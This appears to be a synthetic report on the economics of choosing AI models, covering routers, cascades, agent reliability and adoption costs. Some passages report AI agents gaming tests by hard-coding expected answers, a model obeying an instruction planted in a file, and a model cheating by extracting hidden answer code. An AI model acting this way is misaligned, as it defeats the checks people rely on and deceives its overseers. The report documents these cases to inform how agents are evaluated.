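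Habit can also keep people on weaker models. The best evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in which Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied API use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025, much of the demand for its predecessor switched to it, but a substantial part stayed. Requests about trivia and marketing also stayed with older versions of Google's Gemini for longer than programming requests did with older models. The economists suggest that the old and new Claude models differ in ways benchmarks miss, so some customers may have had good reasons to stay.

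### When a mistake costs more than the model

A small model saves money only if its extra mistakes cost less than the difference in price. Write *s* for the saving per request, *L* for the cost of a mistake, and *p* for each model's chance of making one. The strong model is the cheaper choice overall when

(*p* of the small model − *p* of the strong model) × *L* > *s*.

For the email, *s* is 1.485 cents. If a bad summary wastes a quarter of an hour of the office worker's time, worth $15, the strong model pays for itself by preventing one bad summary in about a thousand emails. If a bad summary wastes only a minute, the model has to prevent one in about 67 emails. If the email contains a veiled threat to sue and missing it costs $10,000, preventing one such mistake in 670,000 emails is enough.

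The worker can't know which of these cases she is in. To detect one extra mistake per thousand, she would have to check several thousand summaries against the originals. At 20 emails per working day, the small model would save her employer only about $74 a year, which doesn't justify that much checking, so it makes sense for her to use the strong model.

The break-even error rate is the same for the company with ten million emails a day, but that company can easily justify measuring the risk to find out whether it needs the more powerful model. A week of an engineer's time at $60 an hour costs $2,400, which the small model would save in less than half an hour.

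AI companies make a related argument for their most expensive models. OpenAI claims that Astra costs less per task because it needs fewer tokens, fewer retries and less rework. Token costs can't be lower in the email example, where a hundred attempts by the small model cost as much as one by Astra. The claim is more plausible for long programming tasks and for models closer in price. Astra costs five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, so it breaks even if it uses a fifth of the tokens, or somewhat more if it also saves someone a round of corrections.

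But fear of mistakes doesn't always lead people to expensive models. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, requests OpenRouter classified as legal went to models with an average input price of $0.16 per million tokens, while the average for requests about search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) was $1.40. Many of the legal requests may have been bulk sorting of documents, where one error matters little. Still, law is a field where we would expect buyers to pay extra for safety, and this average gives no sign that they do.

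### One supplier, one contract

A firm that wants a second supplier has to negotiate another contract, check how that supplier protects its data and connect its software to another API. It also has to keep track of different prices, speeds and outages. Suppose this costs $50,000 in staff time. At a saving of 1.485 cents per email, the firm has to summarise about 3.4 million emails to recover that. With 500 employees who each receive 20 long emails per working day, that takes well over a year, and prices will have changed again by then.

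Buying through an existing supplier can make staying even easier. Firms that already buy computing from Amazon can pay for Claude on the same bill, where it appears as a single line.

This is a good reason to stay with one company, but a weaker reason to use only its strongest model. The contract that covers Claude Fable 5.1 can also cover Haiku 4.5, at a tenth of the price and with no second security review. The customer still has to test the smaller model and rewrite instructions tuned for the larger one, but that is much less work than bringing in a new supplier.

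### Rewards for heavy use

For a few months in 2026, some employers encouraged people to use as many tokens as possible, a fad known as "tokenmaxxing". O'Brien reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia makes the chips that process the tokens, so he had a financial interest in people using more of them.

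Such rewards remove any reason employees had to economise. A competition that counts tokens rewards long reasoning even on simple requests. A target in dollars, like Huang's, also rewards choosing the most expensive model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared tokenmaxxing with the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

By July the fad was fading, because productivity had not risen as much as costs. Wang said token costs at the firms she advises were doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers spending $200 per developer per month, or $4 million a month in total. Companies began looking for software that sends easy requests to cheaper models.

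Email can account for only a small part of that bill. A developer who has Astra summarise 20 emails on each of 21 working days spends $6.30 a month, or about $27 if the model reasons for 1,000 tokens each time. Most of the $200 must go on something else, presumably agents that write code, so a firm that stopped using a top model for email would still pay most of its bill.

### Paying more for less

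If habit and convenience are so strong, buyers should be missing some large savings. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tries to estimate these savings by comparing open and closed models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Anyone can download and run an open model, so many companies compete to host the same one. The makers of closed models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep them private and control who may sell access.

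Closed models cost roughly six times as much as open ones, yet they handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science and typically caught up with the best closed model within months. Even among models with similar prices and test scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less.

Nagle and Yue then simulated moving all of each closed model's traffic, week by week, to an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark, if one existed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million input tokens, while Qwen 3 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cost $0.18. Qwen scored higher on the science test (75% against 67%) and a programming test (52% against 46%), but GPT-4.1 received far more use.

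In the middle estimate, these switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 70.6%, or about $32 million over 14 weeks. Nagle and Yue applied the same percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for API use in 2025, which gives $24.8 billion of unrealised savings. With other estimates of market size and other ways of choosing the replacement, the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

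The $24.8 billion estimate is a large extrapolation from $32 million. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and its customers are unusual. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate cautious, since people who choose a marketplace where switching is easy should be more willing than most to try open models. That is a fair point, but large companies elsewhere may have negotiated discounts and would then save less by switching. The simulation also assumes that the replacement model uses the same number of tokens, so an open model that reasons at greater length could lose part of its price advantage.

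The benchmarks leave out much of what a buyer cares about. A closed model may be more reliable in daily use, and a large supplier offers support and someone to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue list such explanations, along with the cost of adapting software to another model. They also list mistakes, such as some firms' belief that a model trained in China will send their data there even when they run it on their own computers. A manager may also feel safer with a famous supplier, whatever the product is like.

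Some buyers stay with closed models despite the benchmarks for good reasons, and others do so by mistake. Nagle and Yue can't separate the two, so their $24.8 billion figure includes both, and only part of it is waste. They add that buyers could get some of the same savings from newer, cheaper closed models, which would avoid several of the objections.

Even a perfect version of this estimate wouldn't measure overprovision, because every replacement in the simulation scores higher than the model it replaces. The switches raise average benchmark performance by 14.3%. By these scores, buyers were paying too much for too little capability, while the office worker who sends her email to Astra uses more capability than she needs.

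Demirer and colleagues confirm that price is a poor guide to ability. Open models in their data cost about 87% to 90% less than closed ones with the same score on an index of eight benchmarks. A model's score alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in prices.

They also measured how strongly buyers respond to price by comparing companies that host the same open model. Their preferred estimate of the *price elasticity* is −1.11, which means that when one host cuts its price by 1%, it sells about 1.1% more tokens. This is a weak response to a discount on nearly the same product, and some of it comes from OpenRouter's own software, which chooses hosts for customers partly by price, rather than from customers themselves. Speed and data policies differ between hosts, so customers may have reasons to stay with one, but the result is also consistent with customers never revisiting their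 settings.

The estimate also bears on the *Jevons paradox*, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases demand so much that total spending on it rises. This requires an elasticity more negative than −1. The estimate of −1.11 is only slightly past that threshold, and part of it reflects customers switching between hosts. Demand across the whole market must therefore respond less, so Demirer and colleagues doubt that the paradox holds in the short run. They leave open that it might hold over several years, since firms need time to find new uses.

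### Most API use is below the frontier

Customers on OpenRouter sent the great majority of their tokens to models well below the frontier, which suggests that overprovision is not the rule for API traffic. Demirer and colleagues ranked the tokens by the benchmark score of the model that handled them. In December 2025, the median token went to a model that scored 0.44 and the token at the 90th percentile went to one that scored about 0.6, while the best model available scored above 0.7. Scores were this low even though programming, which tends to use strong models, accounted for nearly half of recent tokens.

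Customers also used weaker models for simpler work. The average score of the models they used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. In a later version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) again report that demand for intelligence varies widely between uses.

The 2025 paper's findings on Azure seem to conflict with this. More than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their traffic to one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms with several models are experimenting, and that few match models to tasks. But Azure offered a limited range of models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, where switching is easier, commonly use several models at once.

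Both findings can be true if firms choose a model to suit their main business rather than each task. A translation service picks a cheap model, a maker of programming tools picks a strong one, and each uses its choice for nearly everything. The programming company's customer emails therefore go to the strong model along with its code. A firm that picks a mid-range model may be using one that is stronger than its emails need and too weak for its hardest work, while sending nothing to the most powerful models.

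The common belief that top models mostly handle trivial requests is therefore wrong for most API use, at least on OpenRouter in 2025. It may be closer to the truth for subscriptions, but Opus's small share of Claude's chat conversations suggests that it describes only a minority of use there too. This may have changed during 2026, when OpenAI reported that business users' requests to frontier models were growing faster than their requests overall.

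A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because a model can be well below the frontier and yet stronger than its task requires. The average translation request on OpenRouter went to a model that scored higher than the original GPT-4, which scored 0.24 on the same index. Prices and market shares can't show whether those translations needed anything better than GPT-4. To find out, someone would have to send the same requests to a weaker model and compare the answers.

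## Can each task be sent to the cheapest model that can do it?

Few people will pick a model for every request, but software can do it for them. A *router* estimates how hard a request is before any model answers it, then picks a suitable model. A *cascade* gives every request to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer fails. Prices differ so much between models that both designs seem an easy way to save money, but it is hard to tell cheaply and reliably whether the cheap model's answer is good enough.

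### Guessing beforehand or checking afterwards

To build a router, a developer can collect several thousand old requests, have a cheap model and a strong one answer them all, and record which answer was better. She then trains a small program on these records to estimate how likely the cheap model is to do as well as the strong one, based on the request alone. Requests that score above a threshold she sets, perhaps 80%, go to the cheap model, and the rest go to the strong one. A request to shorten an email about a delivery date might score 97%, while a request to find contradictions in a loan agreement might score 40%. Only one model answers each request, so the router adds little cost or delay, but nothing in the system will detect a wrong estimate.

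In a cascade, the cheap model answers every request first, and each answer then goes through a check, such as software tests, an arithmetic rule, or review by another model or a person. The user receives the answer if it passes. Otherwise, the strong model starts again from the original request, so the company pays for both attempts and the user waits for both.

Both ideas are older than most of the models in this report. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) lists FrugalGPT (2023) as a cascade and RouteLLM (2024) as a learned router. FrugalGPT's developers at Stanford used a small trained model to score each answer, and reported matching GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. RouteLLM's developers trained their router on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

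### The cost of a cascade

Write *c*₁ for the cost of the cheap model per request, *c*₂ for the cost of the strong model, *v* for the cost of checking an answer, and *p* for the share of cheap answers that pass the check. Every request incurs *c*₁ and *v*. The share that fails, 1 − *p*, also incurs *c*₂. The expected cost per request is therefore

*c*₁ + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *c*₂.

Sending everything to the strong model costs *c*₂, so the cascade is cheaper when

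*p* × *c*₂ > *c*₁ + *v*.

The calls to the strong model that the cascade avoids have to be worth more than the cheap model and the checks together.

Financiarul, a Romanian news site, gives the example of a firm processing 1,000 invoices, each with 2,000 input tokens and a 200-token answer. The firm spends about $30 if Claude Fable 5.1 handles them all and about $0.30 if Claude Haiku 5.5 does. If Haiku fails on 300 and the mid-priced Claude Opus 5.5 redoes those, the bill is $3.90. These totals match Anthropic's list prices for Fable and Opus and the price Zvi lists for Haiku. The table adds other arrangements at the same prices, not counting any reasoning tokens.

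| How the firm processes 1,000 invoices | Cost of the models |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 for all | $30.00 |
| Opus 5.5 for all | $12.00 |
| Haiku 5.5 for all | $0.30 |
| Haiku first, Fable redoes 300 | $9.30 |
| Haiku first, Opus redoes 300 | $3.90 |
| Haiku first, Opus checks all and redoes 300 | $12.90 |

Cutting the cost from $30 to $3.90 saves 87%, but some of that saving comes from replacing Fable with Opus. When both setups use the same strong model, the cascade saves a little over two thirds.

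If checking were free, Haiku would hardly need to be any good. It costs 0.03 cents per invoice and Opus costs 1.2 cents, so the cascade would pay for itself if one invoice in 40 passed. But somebody or something has to find the 300 failures, and the $3.90 includes nothing for that. Compared with using Fable for everything, the cascade saves 2.61 cents per invoice, which buys about a second and a half of a checker who costs $60 an hour. Nobody can check an invoice in that time. (If the firm would pay someone to look over Fable's answers anyway, the cost falls on both sides and drops out.)

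A strong model is also too expensive to use as a checker here. To check Haiku's work, Opus must read the invoice and the 200-token answer and reply with a word or two, which costs about 0.9 cents. Reading accounts for most of the cost of having Opus do the job itself, so the firm spends $12.90 on a cascade, compared with $12 for Opus alone.

The remaining option is to use automatic rules. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether an invoice's items add up to its total, whether the supplier is on file and whether the invoice number has appeared before. These checks cost almost nothing, but they won't detect the error if Haiku has entered the delivery date as the payment date.

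### Errors that pass the check

As with the email summaries, the calculation includes only the cheap model's errors that the strong model would have avoided. If *m* is the share of requests where such an error passes the check, and each error costs *L*, these errors add *m* × *L* to the cascade's expected cost per request.

Suppose seven of the 700 invoices that pass are wrong, and Opus would have got five of those right. At $15 each to sort out, the five extra errors cost $75, while the cascade saved $8.10 compared with using Opus for everything. The cascade breaks even at about one extra error per 1,850 invoices, so a firm that adopts it based on token prices alone may well lose money.

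*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a fuller version of this sum, which adds the cost of retries and human review and gives each kind of error its own probability and price. It leaves out harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as a severe medical error, and instead sets a maximum acceptable probability for them, which can't be exceeded to save money on tokens.

They also argue that routing should depend on both how likely an answer is to be wrong and what happens if it is. In their example, an assistant is asked to rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's current returns policy, and decide whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. The account request might be only a sentence long and easy to understand, so a router based only on difficulty could send it to the smallest model. Looking up the returns policy requires an up-to-date document more than a stronger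 model.

Cost per correct answer, a common way to compare such systems, can also be misleading. In another example from Abbas and colleagues, one system gets 20% of requests right at one cent per request, and another gets 90% right at ten cents. The first costs 5 cents per correct answer and the second about 11. But if each correct answer is worth a dollar, the first yields a net 19 cents per request and the second 80 cents.

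### How well routers guess

Researchers often start from an *oracle*, an imaginary router that picks the best model for each request in hindsight. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that on RouterBench, a collection of about 35,000 test questions with answers from 11 models, the oracle would send 52.8% of the questions to models with under 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count roughly measures its size). But these models are now very old, and about three quarters of the questions come from multiple-choice tests.

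Multiple-choice questions inflate an oracle's score. If 11 models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 96% of the time, and the oracle will send the question to that model. No real router could do this, since nothing in the question shows which model will guess correctly. The models in RouterBench don't answer at random, but some of the cheap models' successes are bound to be luck.

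*The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports large potential gains even after correcting its oracle estimates for bias. A perfect router could match the best single model at 85% lower average cost. If tuned for accuracy instead, it would make 54% fewer errors than that model. A free and perfect judge that chose among the models' finished answers would cut errors by 66%, or by 82% with ten attempts. The gap between 54% and 66% illustrates the advantage of choosing after seeing the answers rather than before, although no judge is free or perfect.

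Real routers perform far below these limits. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on more than 400,000 records covering 21 sets of questions and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. The large gap to the oracle arose mainly because routers failed to pick a model that would have answered correctly when one was available. Adding many more models to the pool brought little further improvement.

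The savings that developers advertise may also not carry over to other tasks. RouteLLM, a router that chooses between GPT-4 and a cheaper open model, Mixtral 8x7B, was advertised as cutting costs by more than half without loss of quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) traces this claim to the best of three results. The router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on a test of conversation, but by only 1.49 on school mathematics and 1.41 on a broad exam of academic knowledge.

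Those factors apply when the router recovers half of the difference in quality between the two models. If the strong model scores 90 and the weak one 70, the target is 80. On school mathematics, the router kept about 87% of GPT-4's score and saved about a third of the cost. That might suit a quiz app, but not a bookkeeper. The router still worked when its developers swapped in other pairs of models without retraining it, which is useful when new models arrive every few weeks. It worked less well the more the new pair's strengths and weaknesses differed from the old pair's.

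### Ten building rules

*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a small study from Singapore, compared four models on long tasks of varying difficulty. AI agents running on each model wrote programs to check digital building designs against regulations, such as the minimum size of a parking space. For each of ten rules, the agents wrote a program, ran it on a design that experts had already marked, and revised it for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then scored the program on a second design and priced the tokens at market rates.

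With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the ten programs cost $45.86 and were 97.6% accurate on average. With hindsight, a router that picked the most accurate result for each rule, and the cheapest when results tied, would have spent $33.37, or 27% less, and reached 99.2%. For eight of the ten rules, it would have used models that a firm can run on its own computers.

The 27% combines very different results. On those eight rules, the router would have spent $3.67 where GPT-5.5 cost $19.27, a saving of 81%. But one rule, about the clear width of staircases, cost $24.35 with GPT-5.5, and no cheaper model did as well on it, so it makes up almost three quarters of the router's bill. On another rule, about the height of doors, the router would have spent $5.35 on a result that was better by only one door out of seven than a result that cost 80 cents.

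The study's figures also allow an estimate of what a cascade would have cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, wrote programs for all ten rules for about $12 and was 95.4% accurate. Six of its programs scored perfectly on the second design. If a free check had passed those six and GPT-5.5 had redone the other four, the cascade would have cost about $44, a saving of only 4%, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

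The formula predicts a much larger saving, about a third, from a pass rate of 60% and average costs of $1.20 and $4.59. Its estimate is too high because it assumes that failed tasks cost no more than tasks that pass. In this study the staircase rule was the most expensive task for both models, so the failed attempt cost $7.65 and the successful one that followed cost $24.35. Anand and colleagues suggest passing a task upward as soon as the cheap model stops improving or exceeds its budget. If the cascade had abandoned the staircase attempt after $1, its total saving would have risen from about $2 to almost $9.

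A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap task either. GPT-5.4 Mini cost less than a sixth as much per token as GPT-5.5, but it went through so many more rounds of revision that its programs cost almost as much ($4.00 on average, against $4.59) and were less accurate. The savings can also be larger than list prices suggest. In September 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.05 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Fable cost 74 times as much per task, although its list price is only about 40 to 50 times Luna's. Luna also scored lower, at 52 against 66. A firm has to measure the cost of its own tasks, because list prices could lead it to overestimate or underestimate the savings.

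### Sorting the steps of an agent

An agent's work consists of many small steps, and they don't all need the same model. In a 2025 Nvidia position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues argue that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, so small models can do them at a fraction of the cost. They estimate that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls that three open-source agents make to large models. These estimates were made to support a position, and a more convincing test would swap the models and compare the finished work.

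*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) gives an engineer's account of trying to send each task to the cheapest model that can do it. Mane divides an agent's steps into labour, where someone has already specified the correct result, and judgment, where the model has to decide what is correct. If nobody can write a check for the result before the step runs, he counts the step as judgment and sends it to a frontier model. A 27-billion-parameter model on his own machine came close to a frontier model at making code changes he had already described.

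The same kind of model was bad at checking itself. Mane set a task where the honest result was a failed test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all from one family of models, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected answer directly into the program. A cascade that relied on that test would have accepted the work. In a separate trial, Mane planted a harmless instruction in a file, and the local model obeyed it 16 times out of 20. That is worrying for anyone whose agents read files from strangers.

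Mane also warns of a "verification tax". If a frontier model has to reread everything the cheap model read, as Opus does when it checks every invoice, the firm has only moved the expensive tokens to another step. Reviewing code can take fewer tokens, because the reviewer can read just the specification and the change, and the change is usually much shorter than the material the agent read to make it.

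Some systems apply the same idea within a single answer. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. This saves time because the large model can check the tokens faster than it can write them one by one, but it still takes part in every answer. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that speculative decoding could make large open models up to 6.6 times faster for a single user. That figure comes from simulations of a chip that the authors' company has not yet built.

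### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 to a mass audience in August 2025 with a router that chose, for each message, between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

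So this router appears to have sent more work to expensive processing than people had chosen to send themselves, though most had never touched the setting. Apart from any savings, then, routers can help people who ask a fast model a hard question without realising that a better answer is available. But these better answers cost OpenAI more and make users wait. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for users on its free and cheapest paid plans, who went back to the fast model by default.

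### Routers and spending caps in firms

Companies, unlike free users, pay for the models they use. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) describes routing software that lets a firm set its own priorities for cost, speed and quality, and decide which suppliers it trusts with its data. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy the routing company OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. AI companies also offer menus of models and effort levels, but users have to make the choice themselves.

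Some firms run cascades as well. Sajit Vijayakumar, who heads the banking software company Infosys Finacle, told Business Standard that its clients start with open models on their own hardware, and that the system passes a task to the next model if the first can't do it. He also said the whole industry was doing this, but he sells such systems and so could be expected to think that. Andi Gutmans of Google Cloud said that most of his customers don't need Gemini Pro because the cheaper Gemini Flash is so capable. His remark carries a bit more weight because Google sells both models.

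Spending caps are a less precise way to cut costs than choosing a model for each task. Business Standard reports that Microsoft cut employees' spending on tokens in August 2026, and that Apple was lowering its daily limit per employee from $300 to $200, with plans to reach $100. Even $100 a day would pay for more than 6,000 email summaries from GPT-6 Astra with reasoning turned off, so the limits mainly affect people who run agents for hours. They may respond by switching to a cheaper model, giving the agent less to read, or doing less.

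### Has spending moved to cheaper models?

If routers and caps were working, frontier models should be losing share to cheaper ones. Ramp, which handles corporate spending in the United States, publishes the most detailed figures, but they are mixed.

According to the best-known figure, frontier models' share fell from 53% in early August 2026 to 45% a month later. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, describes this as a share of "AI dollars", while Fortune (2026) calls it a share of usage. Frontier tokens cost more, so they make up a larger share of spending than of tokens. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that frontier models accounted for 67.7% of spending in September and 69.5% in October.

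The two sets of figures are consistent if the 45% counts tokens and frontier tokens cost about two and a half times as much as other tokens on average, a plausible ratio. If the 45% counts dollars, frontier models' share must have jumped by more than 20 points within weeks, or Ramp must have changed which models it counts as frontier. Fortune's reading looks more likely. Either way, the later data show a small move back towards frontier models, so the fall in August isn't evidence of a lasting shift.

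Firms were already cautious about the most expensive model. In the first month after its release, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Ramp thinks the true share was probably lower, because its sample leaned towards technology firms.

Total spending is also a poor guide to whether firms are routing, because prices were falling too. Fortune reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. This average falls when firms switch to cheaper models, but also when the models they already use get cheaper. Spending on tokens grew by only 1.5% over August and September while usage continued to rise, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed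 the slowdown partly to price competition and partly to firms setting budgets and redirecting some requests to cheaper models, but his data don't separate the two effects.

The mix of work is changing too. Customer service and support's share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian considers this work well suited to cheap, fast models. A firm that adds a support chatbot on a small model lowers the share of its tokens that goes to frontier models without moving any existing requests to a cheaper model. Its programmers may still be using the most expensive model for everything.

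## Why is so much work that AI could do still done without it?

A company that wants an AI agent to reconcile its accounts needs someone to explain the job, check the result and fix it when it is wrong. It may also have to change its software, contracts and routines. The price of tokens is rarely the reason a bookkeeper still does this work by hand, since even an agent that costs a few dollars is cheap compared with her wages. Whether the switch is worth making depends first on how often the agent succeeds.

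### Small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, it will get all the steps of a 20-step task right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). To complete 80% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right almost 99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. But failed tests and error messages let agents correct some of their own mistakes. If an agent corrects half of them, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task 60%. When an agent reconciles accounts, totals that disagree reveal some errors, but the totals still agree if it has matched two payments of the same amount to each other's invoices.

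METR's time horizons measure how reliably a model completes whole tasks. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which means the model had at least an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Its 80% horizon was four hours, according to Naam.

These two numbers allow a rough guess about higher success rates. The model has even odds of success on 16-hour tasks and odds of four to one (80%) on tasks a quarter as long. If the curve kept this shape, the model would reach 95% (19 to one) at a nineteenth of the length, about 50 minutes, and 99% at just under ten minutes. But the 16 hours is a minimum. If the 50% figure were higher and the 80% figure stayed the same, the curve would be flatter, and the 95% and 99% horizons would be even shorter.

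METR could give only a minimum estimate because it was running out of hard tasks. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can't do (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The suite it introduced in January had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the figure is for a 50% success rate, as METR's headline numbers usually are, a task of that length will still fail about half the time.

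Reliability appears to be much lower on real work than on benchmarks. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about agents inside their own companies, and finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled people, while an expert who knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. But this can't explain all of it, because Naam calculates that the task lengths predicted from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer than those in the companies' data.

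METR has listed ways in which its tasks are easier than ordinary work, and Witkin bases much of his criticism in *Against the METR graph* on that list. For example, no task involves dealing with other agents, and very few have a penalty for a single mistake, whereas a bookkeeper who pays the wrong supplier can't undo the payment by trying again.

Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.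 Some of the apparent adoption gap may therefore be work that AI can't yet do well enough.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose an agent gets a one-hour task right 80% of the time, and a person needs 15 minutes to check the result. She always spends those 15 minutes, and one time in five she then has to do the hour's work herself. On average the task takes her

15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes,

so she saves 33. If the agent succeeds only half the time and checking takes 30 minutes, the average is 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 minutes, and the gain is gone.

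Write *T* for the time the task takes by hand, *v* for the time it takes to check and *p* for the agent's chance of success. Delegating takes *v* + (1 − *p*) × *T* on average, so it saves time when

*p* × *T* > *v*.

This is the same condition as for a cascade, except that a person replaces the strong model and we count her minutes instead of the cost of tokens. The table shows the average number of minutes she spends on a one-hour task.

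| Agent's success rate | 5 minutes to check | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 18 | 33 | 48 |
| 80% | 17 | 27 | 42 | 57 |
| 50% | 35 | 45 | 60 | 75 |

Quick checking can make up for poor reliability. On a task that would take a worker an hour, an agent that fails half the time saves her an average of 25 minutes if she can check its work in five. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time saves her only 27 minutes if checking takes half an hour.

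The success rate an agent needs for delegation to save time depends on the ratio of checking time to working time, so a 50% chance of success can be good enough for a long task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a programming job that would take a person twelve hours, and running the tests and reading the code take two hours, delegating takes eight hours on average instead of twelve.

Short tasks are less promising because writing the instructions also takes time. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time on a nine-minute task, she can save at most 7.2 minutes on average. Three minutes of explaining and four of checking use up nearly all of that.

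The average can also be a poor guide to how long a task will take on a given occasion. In the 27-minute example, the task takes 15 minutes four times out of five and 75 minutes otherwise. Someone with a client arriving in an hour might sensibly do the work herself.

A model's work is harder to check when the model cheats. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had run in the same basic harness, though it believes the harness's prompts can affect how often models cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. An answer obtained this way would pass an automatic test, so anyone who wants to rely on it must also check how the agent got it, which makes *v* larger.

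On big projects, the agent's own costs also matter. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each one-percent gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and further gains in this contest are hard to find because volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. But METR had seen a similar pattern in earlier tests, where agents were quicker on small, cheap tasks and fell behind as tasks got harder and budgets grew.

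All this favours work that software can check. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can mark the answer, so models become more reliable at such work. The same checks also save time for the person who delegates it. Programming has both advantages, which work such as negotiating with a difficult supplier lacks.

### Costs outside the model

An agent that reconciles accounts needs the bank statements, the ledger and permission to change the ledger. Often the statements are in one system and the ledger in another, and the reason for an odd payment is in somebody's inbox or memory. After the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that finance leaders were convinced AI was inevitable, but that using it depended on returns, clean data and simpler systems. She called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief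 gap", as quoted in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026).

The consultants and software executives in TechTarget's *Breaking through the enterprise AI plateau* have a similar view. Fern Halper, who founded the AI Foundations Group, says firms stalled because they started with easy tools before putting their data, governance and skills in order. Dan Leiva of CXAmplify adds that someone has to keep monitoring an agent after launch, because its input data changes. If a bank changes the layout of its statements, an agent that used to read them correctly may start to misread them.

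Such costs may help explain why many organisations try AI agents without going on to use them widely. TechTarget cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents, but no more than 10% were using them at scale in any single business function.

The risk of legal liability can stop an AI project. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, reports that banks worry about having to pay when a rogue agent uses a customer's account to make an unwanted purchase. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consultancy AlixPartners, told her that anyone who might be liable further down the chain "is just stopping the activity". A bank can estimate how often an agent will make such a purchase, but it may not know who will pay until a court or regulator decides.

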